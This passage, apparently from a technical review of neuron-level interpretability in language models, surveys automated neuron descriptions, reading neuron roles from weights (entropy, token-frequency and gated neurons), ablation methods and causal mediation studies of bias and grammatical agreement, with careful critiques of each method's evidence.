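The automated descriptions scored higher than the human's with both simulators, but each was the best of 25 attempts, while the human made about three attempts per neuron. The fine-tuned simulator had also been trained on descriptions written by a similar model, which may favour the automated ones.

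The difference between 0.61 and the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL does not show that descriptions are now four times as good. Changing the simulator alone raised the score from 0.38 to 0.61, and the two projects used different models, texts and mixes of top and random excerpts. Choi and colleagues also found "bible" neurons that are active on text with no biblical content, and they conclude that applications need a score that measures precision.

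More recent work gives further reasons to treat these scores cautiously. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the procedure account for most of the variation in scores for SAE features. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies shortcuts in evaluation data that make it possible to score descriptions without reading them.

Newer methods also aim for more precise descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating language-model agents to describe polysemantic neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. For one neuron, Choi and colleagues' method produced a long description about instructions in which items "are combined, performed in a sequence, or linked together". The *NeuronScope* description covers only instructions that require actions in a precise order. A narrower description is easier to prove wrong, but comparing the two doesn't show which is right.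 Tigges and colleagues had agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The resulting descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate, although the comparison was with random text.

### Meanings that depend on the strength of the activation

Apart from the agents' experiments, all the methods described so far rely mainly on top activations. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour one wants to explain sometimes depends on weaker activations, which their descriptions may not cover.

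Evidence from image classifiers suggests that this matters. Mu and Andreas found that 31% of neurons responded to unrelated things at their highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) examined 128 neurons over their whole activation range and found that about 85% responded to unrelated things.

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) studied hidden-state neurons in BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. They used texts labelled by category, including news articles about world affairs, sport, business, or science and technology. For each category, a neuron's activations roughly followed a bell curve. In the neurons they ranked highest for a category, the curves for different categories had different averages and overlapped only partly, while in the lowest-ranked neurons the curves overlapped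 heavily.

For example, they associate neuron 1525 in Llama mainly with science and technology. Articles near the middle of its range were about computer chips. Articles near the top mixed technology with business, such as one about Wi-Fi subscription plans. An article near the bottom was about a genetic change that produced marathon runners. A description based only on the top articles would have made this look more like a business neuron.

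Haider and colleagues then tested whether they could remove one category while leaving the others alone. For each neuron and category, they computed the average μ and standard deviation σ of the activations and defined a range:

range = [μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

A larger τ gives a wider range. They intervened on the neuron only when its activation fell inside the range. This damaged other categories less than masking the whole neuron did, by up to 25 percentage points (14 on Llama). Some of this advantage is automatic, because the method leaves many activations unchanged.

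The experiment shows that the level of a neuron's activation carries information, but not that each range has its own meaning. A neuron whose activation rises as a text becomes more commercial would also have different average activations for sport, technology and business. Haider and colleagues also count a neuron as polysemantic if it ranks in the top 30% by maximum activation for more than one category. A residual-stream coordinate that is large on every input would count as polysemantic without representing any of the categories.

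MLP neurons may behave differently from hidden-state neurons, which take a wide range of values on ordinary text. The MLP nonlinearity keeps many activations close to zero, so the activation ranges that matter could be fewer and more extreme.

### What a description of inputs leaves out

Even a perfect description of when a neuron activates would not include the effect of that activation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be making a capital letter more likely in the next word or helping the model count sentences. In either case, the neuron would have the same top passages, description and score.

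The ablation score doesn't solve this problem, even though it measures changes in the model's output. If GPT-4 simulated the full-stop neuron perfectly, the description "full stops" would get an ablation score of 1 whether the neuron affects capital letters or counting. The test only shows that the description predicts the activations that matter, because the model's own weights determine how those activations affect the output.

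*ADAG* (2026) addresses this by writing two descriptions. For the first, a language model receives excerpts that activate the neuron and describes what they have in common. For the second, it receives prompts with possible next tokens, each scored from −10 to 10 for how strongly the neuron suppresses or promotes it, and describes the continuations that the neuron affects. The second description depends on the chosen prompts, much as top passages depend on the text collection. Researchers can also study an MLP neuron's possible effects from its fixed output vector, without choosing any text.

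## Reading a neuron's role from its weights

Researchers can form hypotheses about an MLP neuron's role from its weights, without running the model. The input vector suggests what the neuron responds to. The output vector o, which is multiplied by the activation a, suggests which words the neuron makes more or less likely.

Reading o takes one matrix multiplication. The unembedding, which turns the final residual stream into word scores, contains one vector w for each word in the vocabulary. If nothing between the neuron and the end of the model changes the neuron's contribution, then:

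change in a word's score = a × (w · o)

Only *a* depends on the text, so sorting the vocabulary by *w · o* gives a fixed list, with the words the neuron promotes at one end and those it suppresses at the other.

Suppose that the vocabulary has three words, all with the same score at first, and that the neuron's activation is 2:

| Word | w · o | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
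|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 1 | +2 | 33.3% | 78.6% |
| milk | 0.25 | +0.5 | 33.3% | 17.5% |
| brick | −0.5 | −1 | 33.3% | 3.9% |

The score of "milk" rises, but its probability falls because the score of "tea" rises more. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If this were a gated neuron with an activation of −2, the probability of "brick" would rise to 78.6%, "tea" would fall to 3.9%, and "milk" would again end up at 17.5%.

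### MLP blocks as key-value memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known version of this way of reading weights. A key-value memory compares a query with many stored keys and returns a mixture of their values, weighted by how well each key matches. An MLP block has nearly the same formula, with the neurons' input vectors as keys and their output vectors as values. The main difference is that the mixing weights in a standard memory must add up to 1.

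This is true of any MLP block, even an untrained one, so it doesn't show that the keys and values hold anything recognisable. To test whether they do, Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They picked ten random neurons from each layer and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

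All 160 neurons had at least one identifiable pattern, and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered 65% to 80% of the texts. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were "shallow", such as a shared last word. One neuron in layer 1 responded to texts ending in "substitutes", whether these were football players or materials. From layer 10 upwards, most patterns were about meaning. One neuron in layer 16 responded to texts that were all about television programmes but had no wording in common.

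A second experiment, on 1,600 neurons, supports this shift without relying on human judgement. Removing the last word of a text changed a neuron's activation more than removing the first word, but removing the last word had less effect in the upper layers.

The annotation is weaker evidence. Three texts out of 25 is a low threshold, each neuron had only one annotator, and Geva and colleagues report no comparison with random texts. An average of 3.6 patterns per neuron suggests that many of these neurons are polysemantic. This half of the study also relied on activating text, so only the other half tests what one can read from weights.

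One study took each neuron's top word according to its output vector and checked whether that word came next in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose quickly, up to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a word picked at random from the vocabulary of about 268,000.

That baseline is too easy to beat, because a few common words make up much of any English text, and "the" accounts for roughly one word in twenty. Pairing each neuron's top word with another neuron's text would have been a fairer comparison. The results are more convincing for neurons whose output vectors strongly favour one word. Geva and colleagues examined the 100 most extreme cases, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top word followed at least one of the 50 texts that most activated the neuron. In one of the best examples,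 the top word was "part", which followed 92% of the 50 texts.

Even an accurate word list for one neuron is a poor guide to what the whole block does. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical text. In at least 68% of cases, the top word of the block's total output was not the top word of any single neuron.

### Concepts in the word lists

In a follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), annotators directly examined the top 30 words for random neurons from the same Wikipedia model and from GPT-2, and marked words that shared a concept with at least three others. One GPT-2 neuron had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top of its list, and another had "which", "whose" and "whom".

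| Vector | Top words that fit a concept, GPT-2 | Wikipedia model |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron's output vector | 37% | 55% |
| Random vector with similar statistics | 16% | 23% |
| Total output of an MLP block | 12% | 20% |

The last row leaves out concepts that were merely function words or punctuation. With those included, the figures are 46% and 39%.

Concepts appeared in all layers, unlike the matches with the next word. The two findings are compatible because an early neuron could add something like "food and drink" to the residual stream for later layers to use, even where no such word comes next. Nearly two-thirds of the top words in GPT-2 fitted no concept that annotators could identify. The annotators may have missed patterns in some of the lists, since many entries were rare words or word fragments.

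The 2020 paper suggested that MLP blocks might "veto" the leading candidate for the next word. The 2022 paper tested this by examining the ten neurons with the largest contributions whenever the leading word changed. In a 24-layer GPT-2, these neurons raised the score of a word that took the lead and kept it by 1.3 on average, and the strongest of them raised it by 8.5. When a word lost the lead, their average effect on its score was only 0.1. Words therefore seem to lose the lead mostly because others overtake them, as "milk" did in the example. In the Wikipedia model, the averages were near zero in both cases, so the evidence from that model is weaker.

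Geva and colleagues also tested whether the lists predict how a neuron affects generated text. They chose ten GPT-2 neurons with top words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts selected to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, although the model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Ten neurons selected with an automatic toxicity score lowered the share only to 52.7%.

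Researchers still use the key-value view. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares key-value memories with SAE features and finds them nearly as interpretable.

### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 have long output vectors that barely change any word's score relative to the others. Their word lists suggest that they do nothing. But training penalises large weights, so it should have shrunk these vectors if they were useless. Researchers had come across such neurons while looking for ones that recur in separately trained models, and had named them entropy neurons. (Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next words, so high entropy means low confidence.)

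Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these neurons affect the output. The explanation depends on the final normalisation, a step between the last layer and the unembedding that subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

1. The unembedding of GPT-2 Small turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores. About a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on any score. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions an effective null space.
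2. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into this null space, so they make the residual vector longer without directly changing the scores.
3. The final normalisation divides the whole vector by a number that grows with its length, so everything outside the null space shrinks.
4. All the scores therefore move closer together by the same factor. Their order stays the same, but the probabilities become more even.

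In the three-word example, the final scores are 3, 1.5 and 0 above the lowest one. If an entropy neuron doubles the length of the vector, these differences become 1.5, 0.75 and 0, and the probabilities change from 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9% to about 59%, 28% and 13%. "Tea" is still the most likely word, but the prediction is less confident.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the change in the model's prediction error, or loss. They did this twice for each neuron, and in the second run they kept the normalisation's divisor at its original value:

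total effect = average |change in loss| with the divisor free to change

direct effect = average |change in loss| with the divisor held fixed

share through normalisation = 1 − direct effect / total effect

For instance, if a neuron has a total effect of 0.020 and a direct effect of 0.004, the indirect path accounts for the remaining 0.016, a share of 80%. This isn't strictly a share, because the two paths can partly cancel. For entropy neurons, it was around 80% in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. For 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly.

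Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide an independent check in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the changing divisor with a constant throughout GPT-2 and briefly trained the models to adapt. The models predicted text almost as well as before, and their entropy neurons were inactive, as expected if these neurons work through the divisor.

### What entropy neurons are for

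Stolfo and colleagues looked most closely at neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. It slightly worsens correct predictions and greatly reduces the penalty for some that are confidently wrong. They describe this as hedging. In one text, the model was wrongly confident that "Mes" would continue as "otherapy", and the neuron's activity reduced the penalty.

Repeated text is useful for observing this, because a model's predictions become very confident once it detects a repetition. When Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens twice in a row, neuron 2378 became much more active in the second half. Reducing its activation to its first-half average lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. In natural text with short repeated phrases, the reduction was at most 20%.

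Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Copying Modulation* that entropy neurons also stop models from copying false statements. They gave models prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". When they fixed 12 entropy neurons at their average values, Phi-1.5 changed its answer from "English" to "Japanese".

Such cases were rare. When Tighidet and colleagues ablated these neurons, only 0.4% of the answers that had agreed with the model's own knowledge switched to the false statement, compared with 0.2% when they ablated random neurons. The effect was clearer for answers that had matched neither source, of which 2.5% switched, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. The models always gave their most likely next token, and a neuron that only rescales the scores cannot change which token is most likely. The switches must therefore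 come from whatever direct effect these neurons still have on the scores.

Tighidet and colleagues also found that the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have shorter output vectors than other neurons, so length is not a reliable way to find them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) uses length as one of its criteria for finding entropy neurons in models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The two versions shared most of their entropy neurons, with very similar weights, and the paper concludes that these neurons can't explain why the versions differ in confidence. But neurons with the same weights can still be active more often or more strongly in one version, and comparing weights can't rule this out.

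### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues found another kind of neuron that regulates confidence, the token-frequency neuron. It shifts every token's score in proportion to the logarithm of that token's frequency, which moves the model's predictions towards or away from the overall token frequencies. Without any information about the context, a model does best by giving each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, and Pythia's predictions do move closer to these frequencies when it is uncertain.

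The test is similar to the one for entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average, then restored the part of the scores that lies along the frequency direction. They measured how much of the effect on the loss disappeared. For the strongest neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, about 60% did.

One of these neurons, in the last layer of Pythia 410M, promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. This moves the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. From the weights alone, one would expect the opposite effect, since they show which tokens the neuron promotes but not what the model would predict without it.

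### Comparing a gated neuron's input and output weights

Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons by whether they write to the same directions that they read from. A gated neuron reads from two directions, its gate vector and its up vector. They measure alignment with the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Values above 0.5 or below −0.5 count as aligned:

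| Up vector and output vector | Gate aligned with output | Gate not aligned with output |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite directions | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Not aligned | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

Only the size of the cosine between the gate and output vectors matters, because reversing both the up vector and the output vector flips the cosine's sign without changing the neuron's behaviour.

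An enrichment neuron strengthens a direction already present in the residual stream. One in OLMo-7B promotes "review" when the stream already points towards "review". A depletion neuron weakens the direction it detects. A conditional neuron strengthens or weakens its up direction, mainly when its gate detects something else. For example, it might strengthen "review" only where the model predicts a verb.

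In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons fell outside the orthogonal-output class, and in layers 7 to 11 as many as half did. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. Chance can't explain why so many neurons fell outside the orthogonal-output class, since random vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. All 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined broadly showed mostly enrichment in the early-middle layers and a shift towards depletion in the last few. In GPT-2, which has no gates, depletion is more common in early layers.

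Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the enrichment neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" when the residual stream represents "Ireland", and that the late depletion neurons remove information that isn't needed to predict the next word. These are hypotheses, because they did not ablate any neurons.

The gate and up vectors are usually close to perpendicular, but this is poor evidence that a neuron combines two unrelated ideas, because perpendicular vectors can still detect the same thing. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron that reads both directions has a strong positive activation only if both are present, which makes it more precise than a neuron that reads one direction twice. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. One of their example neurons promotes "well", and its strongest positive activation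 was at "Oh" in a text that read "Oh, well".

### First-layer neurons that respond to context

The neurons so far are mostly in late layers, where output vectors are easiest to read. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, starts at the other end of GPT-2 Small and reads what first-layer neurons respond to. The obstacle is attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens in proportions that depend on the text. For one attention head, the weight on token i is:

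weight = pᵢ × cᵢ / D, where D = Σ pⱼcⱼ

Here p is the head's preference for a position, c depends on which token is there, and D is the sum over all positions, which makes the weights add up to 1. The difficulty is that D depends on every token in the text. But some heads spread their attention over hundreds of tokens, largely regardless of which tokens these are. For such heads, D averages over so many tokens that it hardly changes from text to text.

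Gibson found six such heads in the first layer. He measured D for each on a single "calibration text" and then treated it as a constant. With D fixed, each token in the vocabulary makes a fixed contribution k to a given neuron, which he can calculate from the weights:

contribution of the six heads to the neuron's input ≈ Σ pᵢ × k(tokenᵢ)

This is a weighted word count of the preceding text. Sorting the vocabulary by k shows what kind of text raises the neuron's input. For neuron 704, k is highest for tokens such as "favour", "centre", "behaviour" and "NHS", and lowest for "favor", "center", "mom" and "gotten". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. It was not active on the calibration text, so Gibson could not have found it there by looking at activations.

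He found hundreds of such neurons, including ones for astronomy, program code and religion. Across 1,000 web texts, the estimated contributions had a median correlation of 0.95 with the real ones. The estimates were too low for the religion neuron on the Bible, which has an unusual proportion of very common words.

The correlation covers only what the six heads add to the neuron's input when the current token is "the", not the neuron's full activation or its effect on later layers. The method is also limited to the first layer, and it doesn't work for models with rotary position encoding, which most recent models use, because in these models a head can favour different tokens at different positions.

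### Where reading weights fails

Output vectors in early layers are the hardest to interpret. Geva and colleagues suggest that lower layers may represent words in a different space from the one the unembedding uses. If so, multiplying an early output vector by the unembedding could produce a misleading list of words as easily as a meaningless one.

Later layers can also reverse a component's apparent effect. Stolfo and colleagues found this with induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated text. When they switched off the main induction head, the activation of entropy neuron 2378 on repeated text fell from about 9 to about 4, so the head evidently helps activate the neuron. But for most of the entropy neurons, the product of the induction heads' outputs and the neuron's input weights is often negative, which would suggest that the heads suppress the neuron. Components in between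 must turn the negative signal into a positive one. Reading an early MLP neuron's role from its output vector can go wrong in the same way.

The normalisation causes errors even without later layers. Baroni and colleagues compared two measures of an attention head's direct effect on the correct word's score in GPT-2 Small: the usual estimate, which treats the divisor as fixed, and the effect of removing the head's output at the end of the model. The average error was 49% of the average effect.

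Weights also don't show which inputs occur in practice. The gate and up vectors of the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B have a cosine of 0.72, with signs chosen so that its output vector points towards "again". The neuron suppresses "again" when its gate and up activations have opposite signs, which would happen on only about a quarter of tokens if residual vectors pointed equally often in all directions. From the weights alone, one would therefore expect the neuron to mostly promote "again", but Gerstner and Schütze were surprised to find that it often suppresses "again" on real text.

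In extreme cases, a neuron's weights can show a response that almost never happens. Some of the first-layer neurons that Gibson's method selected had only "glitch tokens", odd strings that hardly ever occur in ordinary text, at the top of their lists. These neurons may have another role on real text, but their most prominent weights don't show it.

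## Ablating neurons and changing their activations

To test a hypothesis about a neuron's role, researchers change its activation while the model runs. There are four common interventions:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a sample of text.
- Resampling ablation sets it to the value the neuron takes on a different input.
- Amplification multiplies it by a number greater than 1.

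Suppose that a neuron's activation is 5.5 after plural subjects, 4.5 after singular ones and 5 on average. On a sentence with a plural subject, the interventions do the following:

| Intervention | New activation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | 5 | −0.5 |
| Resampling from a singular sentence | 4.5 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −5.5 |
| Amplification by 2 | 11 | +5.5 |

Mean ablation removes the information about number and disturbs little else. Zero ablation moves the activation 11 times as far, to a value the neuron may never take on ordinary text. Any mistakes the model then makes may be unrelated to number, because the later layers are receiving an input unlike any they received in training. The problem is smaller for a ReLU neuron that is inactive on most tokens, since zero is its usual value.

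### How much the replacement value matters

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, measured this effect directly. Their "neurons" were the outputs of attention heads, not MLP neurons. They chose half of these at random, replaced their activations in different ways, and measured how often the model still predicted the right token:

| Replacement value | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large |
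|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% |
| The neuron's most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Values from random input | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% | 16.1–24.8% |

All the replacements remove the chosen neurons' information about the current text, so the differences between rows come from the replacement values. Replacing activations with zero worked almost as well as using the mean because most of these neurons have activations centred on zero. Pochinkov and colleagues recommend the most common value, but its advantage is small, and it disappeared in RoBERTa when they ablated 90% of the neurons. Their resampling was unusually disruptive because the random inputs included strings of random characters. Values from a closely matched sentence should disturb the model much less.

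The choice can also change how a random-neuron control turns out. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, studied seven models and 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of hidden-state neurons whose activations differed most in size between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then ablated these neurons and tested how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability:

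| Ablation | Drop with selected neurons | Drop with random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, 1% of neurons | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| Mean, 1% of neurons | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |
| Zero, 5% of neurons | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |

With zero ablation of 1% of neurons, the selected neurons look more than four times as important as random ones. With mean ablation, removing the selected neurons does about the same damage as before, but removing random neurons does nearly as much. The difference between the two methods probably comes mostly from GPT-2 XL and Gemma, because in the other five models average activations are close to zero and the methods are almost identical. These results are averages, and the models differ widely. Zeroing the selected 1% lowered Gemma's score by 20.91 points and DeepSeek's by only 0.76.

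### Redundant neurons

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, ablating one neuron at a time can miss neurons that matter. Suppose that an output equals the larger of two activations, A and B, and both are 1:

| Neurons removed | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing A and B separately would suggest that neither has any effect, although together they determine the output completely. The ten short-range number units in the LSTM were a real example. Testing every pair would reveal that A and B are redundant, but a model with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, and the redundant group may be larger than two. Researchers therefore usually rank neurons first and then ablate the top ones together, but a ranking based on single ablations would put A and B at the bottom.

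### Causal mediation analysis

Causal mediation analysis replaces a neuron's activation with the value it would have on a specific alternative text. The method comes from research on cause and effect in fields such as medicine. For example, if a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, the aspirin may also affect their recovery. The drug then has a direct effect on recovery and an indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator.

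Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons as mediators of gender bias in GPT-2. For a text such as "The nurse said that", they compared the probabilities of the two pronouns:

y = P(he) / P(she)

GPT-2 gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", y rose to about 13.1. Three quantities describe this change, each averaged over many texts:

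total effect = y(changed text) / y(original text) − 1

indirect effect of neuron z = y(original text, with z at its value on the changed text) / y(original text) − 1

direct effect = y(changed text, with z at its value on the original text) / y(original text) − 1

In the nurse example, the total effect is about 93. If giving one neuron its "man" value raised y from 0.14 to 0.21, that neuron's indirect effect would be 0.21 / 0.14 − 1 = 0.5.

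Vig and colleagues changed hidden-state neurons at the profession word in 2,873 texts, made from 17 templates and 169 professions. The total effect averaged 112.3 in GPT-2 Small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights. The largest indirect effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer, with a smaller rise in the middle layers. Swapping the top 4% of neurons together matched the effect of swapping all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the embeddings and first layer. The same coordinate often had a similar effect in several successive layers, as expected for hidden-state neurons.

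The method also finds neurons that carry the ordinary meaning of "man", so these neurons are not necessarily responsible for bias. Even if the model were perfectly unbiased about nurses, with a y of 1 for the original text, "man" would still raise y to about 13, giving a total effect of about 12.

The indirect effects of single neurons in GPT-2 Small added up to 4.0, compared with 112.3 for all neurons together. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another's effects. But y is a ratio, so even independent effects multiply. If 100 neurons each raise y by 5%, their separate effects add up to 5, while together they multiply y by 1.05¹⁰⁰, an effect of about 130. The gap between 4.0 and 112.3 therefore does not by itself show that neurons interact, though Vig and colleagues report that their findings also hold for other measures of bias.

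The pattern across layers differed in other architectures. In XLNet, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, the effects declined more gradually towards the last layer, and in Transformer-XL, a model designed for long contexts, they rose through the first third of the layers. Vig and colleagues have no explanation for these differences.

### Subject-verb agreement in three architectures

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to grammatical number. Given "The mother behind the cars", the model should prefer "approves" to "approve". They defined y as the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right form, and changed the text by making the subject plural. They tested Transformer-XL, XLNet and five sizes of GPT-2, with 300 texts for each of six sentence structures.

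Total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly followed the subject. They were larger when adverbs came between the subject and verb, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming. They were smaller when a phrase containing another noun came between them. Larger models did not consistently show larger effects.

For the indirect effects, Finlayson and colleagues averaged the 5% of hidden-state neurons with the largest effects in each layer:

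| Model | Verb directly after the subject | Other words in between |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Effects rise towards the last layer | Peaks at the embeddings and in the upper-middle layers, then a fall to zero |
| Transformer-XL | As in GPT-2 | As in GPT-2 |
| XLNet | Effects approach zero in the last layer | Similar to the adjacent case |

A single adverb switched GPT-2 from the first pattern to the second. Finlayson and colleagues infer that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two mechanisms for agreement, while XLNet has one. They suggest that XLNet's training on many word orders prevents it from developing a separate mechanism for adjacent words.

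Part of this may have a simpler explanation, if the swap takes place at the subject, as it did at the profession word in Vig and colleagues' experiment. When the verb comes right after the subject, GPT-2 predicts it from the subject's final vector, so the subject's last-layer neurons affect the prediction directly. When other words come between them, GPT-2 predicts the verb at the word just before it, which can only get information from the subject through attention in earlier layers. Changing the subject's last-layer neurons then can't affect the prediction, whatever mechanism the model uses. XLNet predicts a word at a placeholder for that word, not at the word before it, which would explain why its last layer has almost no effect in either case.

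This can't be the whole explanation, because Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, also found two patterns in BERT-style models, which predict a masked verb even when it directly follows the subject.

In GPT-2 Medium, structures that linguists would consider similar also shared more of their top neurons, most clearly in layer 21 of 24. XLNet showed less overlap than GPT-2 Medium, although a single mechanism should produce more.

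### Agreement neurons across languages

Mueller and colleagues tested multilingual BERT, the GPT-style multilingual model XGLM, and one BERT-style model each for English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They compared the 30 neurons with the largest indirect effects for each language and sentence structure.

In English, different agreement structures shared many of these neurons. As controls, Mueller and colleagues repeated the analysis with common word pairs, such as "coaxial cable", and typical descriptions, such as "red apple". The agreement neurons had almost no overlap with the neurons for either control, so they don't simply track which words tend to occur together. These controls are more informative than a random set of neurons because they compare agreement with other tasks the model has to perform.

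The overlap was much lower across languages. It was still well above chance in XGLM, but mostly not significant in multilingual BERT. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found similarly mixed results in Gemma, where English shared about 10% of its selected agreement neurons with Russian and 2% with Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more neurons for subject-verb agreement.

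Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found that different types of agreement in English shared 15% to 23% of their selected neurons with each other and 6% to 8% with other phenomena. However, when they replaced a noun or verb with another that kept the sentence grammatical, the neurons that responded overlapped with the agreement neurons by 13%. Some of the shared neurons may therefore respond to unexpected words in general.

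To estimate how many neurons agreement requires, Mueller and colleagues swapped larger and larger groups of neurons, starting with those that had the largest effects. For simple English sentences, swapping the first 4.5% of XGLM's neurons had the same effect as swapping all of them. The effect kept growing until 16.5% were swapped, then fell because many of the remaining neurons push weakly towards the wrong verb form. In multilingual BERT, the effect peaked at about 340, although the total effect was close to zero. Swapping a small group of neurons can thus have a much stronger effect than swapping all of them.

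### Neurons labelled by semantic role

Many functions, unlike subject-verb agreement, have no obvious pair of matched texts. For these functions, researchers usually select neurons by their activations, label the group, and test the label by ablating or amplifying the neurons. For the test to support the label, changing these neurons should do more damage than changing random ones, and the damage should be mostly to the named function.

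Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, looked for MLP neurons that represent who did what to whom. They trained four small models on Wikipedia text and selected up to 20 neurons per layer whose activations helped to separate roles such as agent (the one who acts), time and location. They set these neurons' weights to zero, fine-tuned the model to answer questions about roles, and measured its score on questions about the ablated role. For the agent neurons, their reported scores and changes imply the following:

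| Model size | Agent score without ablation | With agent neurons removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 2.9% | 0.0% | −2.9 |
| 3.2 million | 13.4% | 11.5% | −1.9 |
| 18.9 million | 12.5% | 14.4% | +1.9 |
| 56.7 million | 9.6% | 24.0% | +14.4 |

Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that agent neurons help small models but interfere with the task in larger ones, but the table gives little support for this. The intact models can barely do the task in this test, although models of the same four sizes score 45% to 66% overall in the main fine-tuning experiment. The results also come from a single training run for each model and role, without a random-neuron control. All the agent scores are multiples of 1/104, which suggests the test contained 104 agent questions. The drops of 2.9 and 1.9 points would then correspond to three and two answers.

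The improvement in the largest model was not specific to agents either. Removing its agent neurons raised the overall score by 5.8 points, and removing its "manner" neurons raised it by 4.6. Because the model was fine-tuned after the ablation, it could also have learned to use other neurons. The experiment therefore tests whether the neurons are necessary for learning the task, not whether a trained model uses them.

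Their follow-up on GPT-2 and Pythia is more convincing. Here Griffiths and Musolesi trained only a small output layer, then zeroed the neurons without further training. They used five random seeds and included random neurons:

| Model | Agent neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Pythia, 70 million | −8.3 | −0.4 |
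| Pythia, 160 million | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| Pythia, 410 million | +0.5 | +0.1 |

The selected neurons clearly matter in the smallest model of each family. In larger models the effect shrinks to about zero. The +0.5 doesn't show a reversal, since its standard deviation is 1.5. The larger models may rely on more neurons for agents, or they may have extra copies of the information, which the selection missed.

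### Language-specific neurons

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a widely used way to find MLP neurons for a particular language, called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each neuron they measure how often its activation is above zero in each language, rescale these frequencies so that they add up to 1, and compute the entropy:

LAPE = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, summed over languages k

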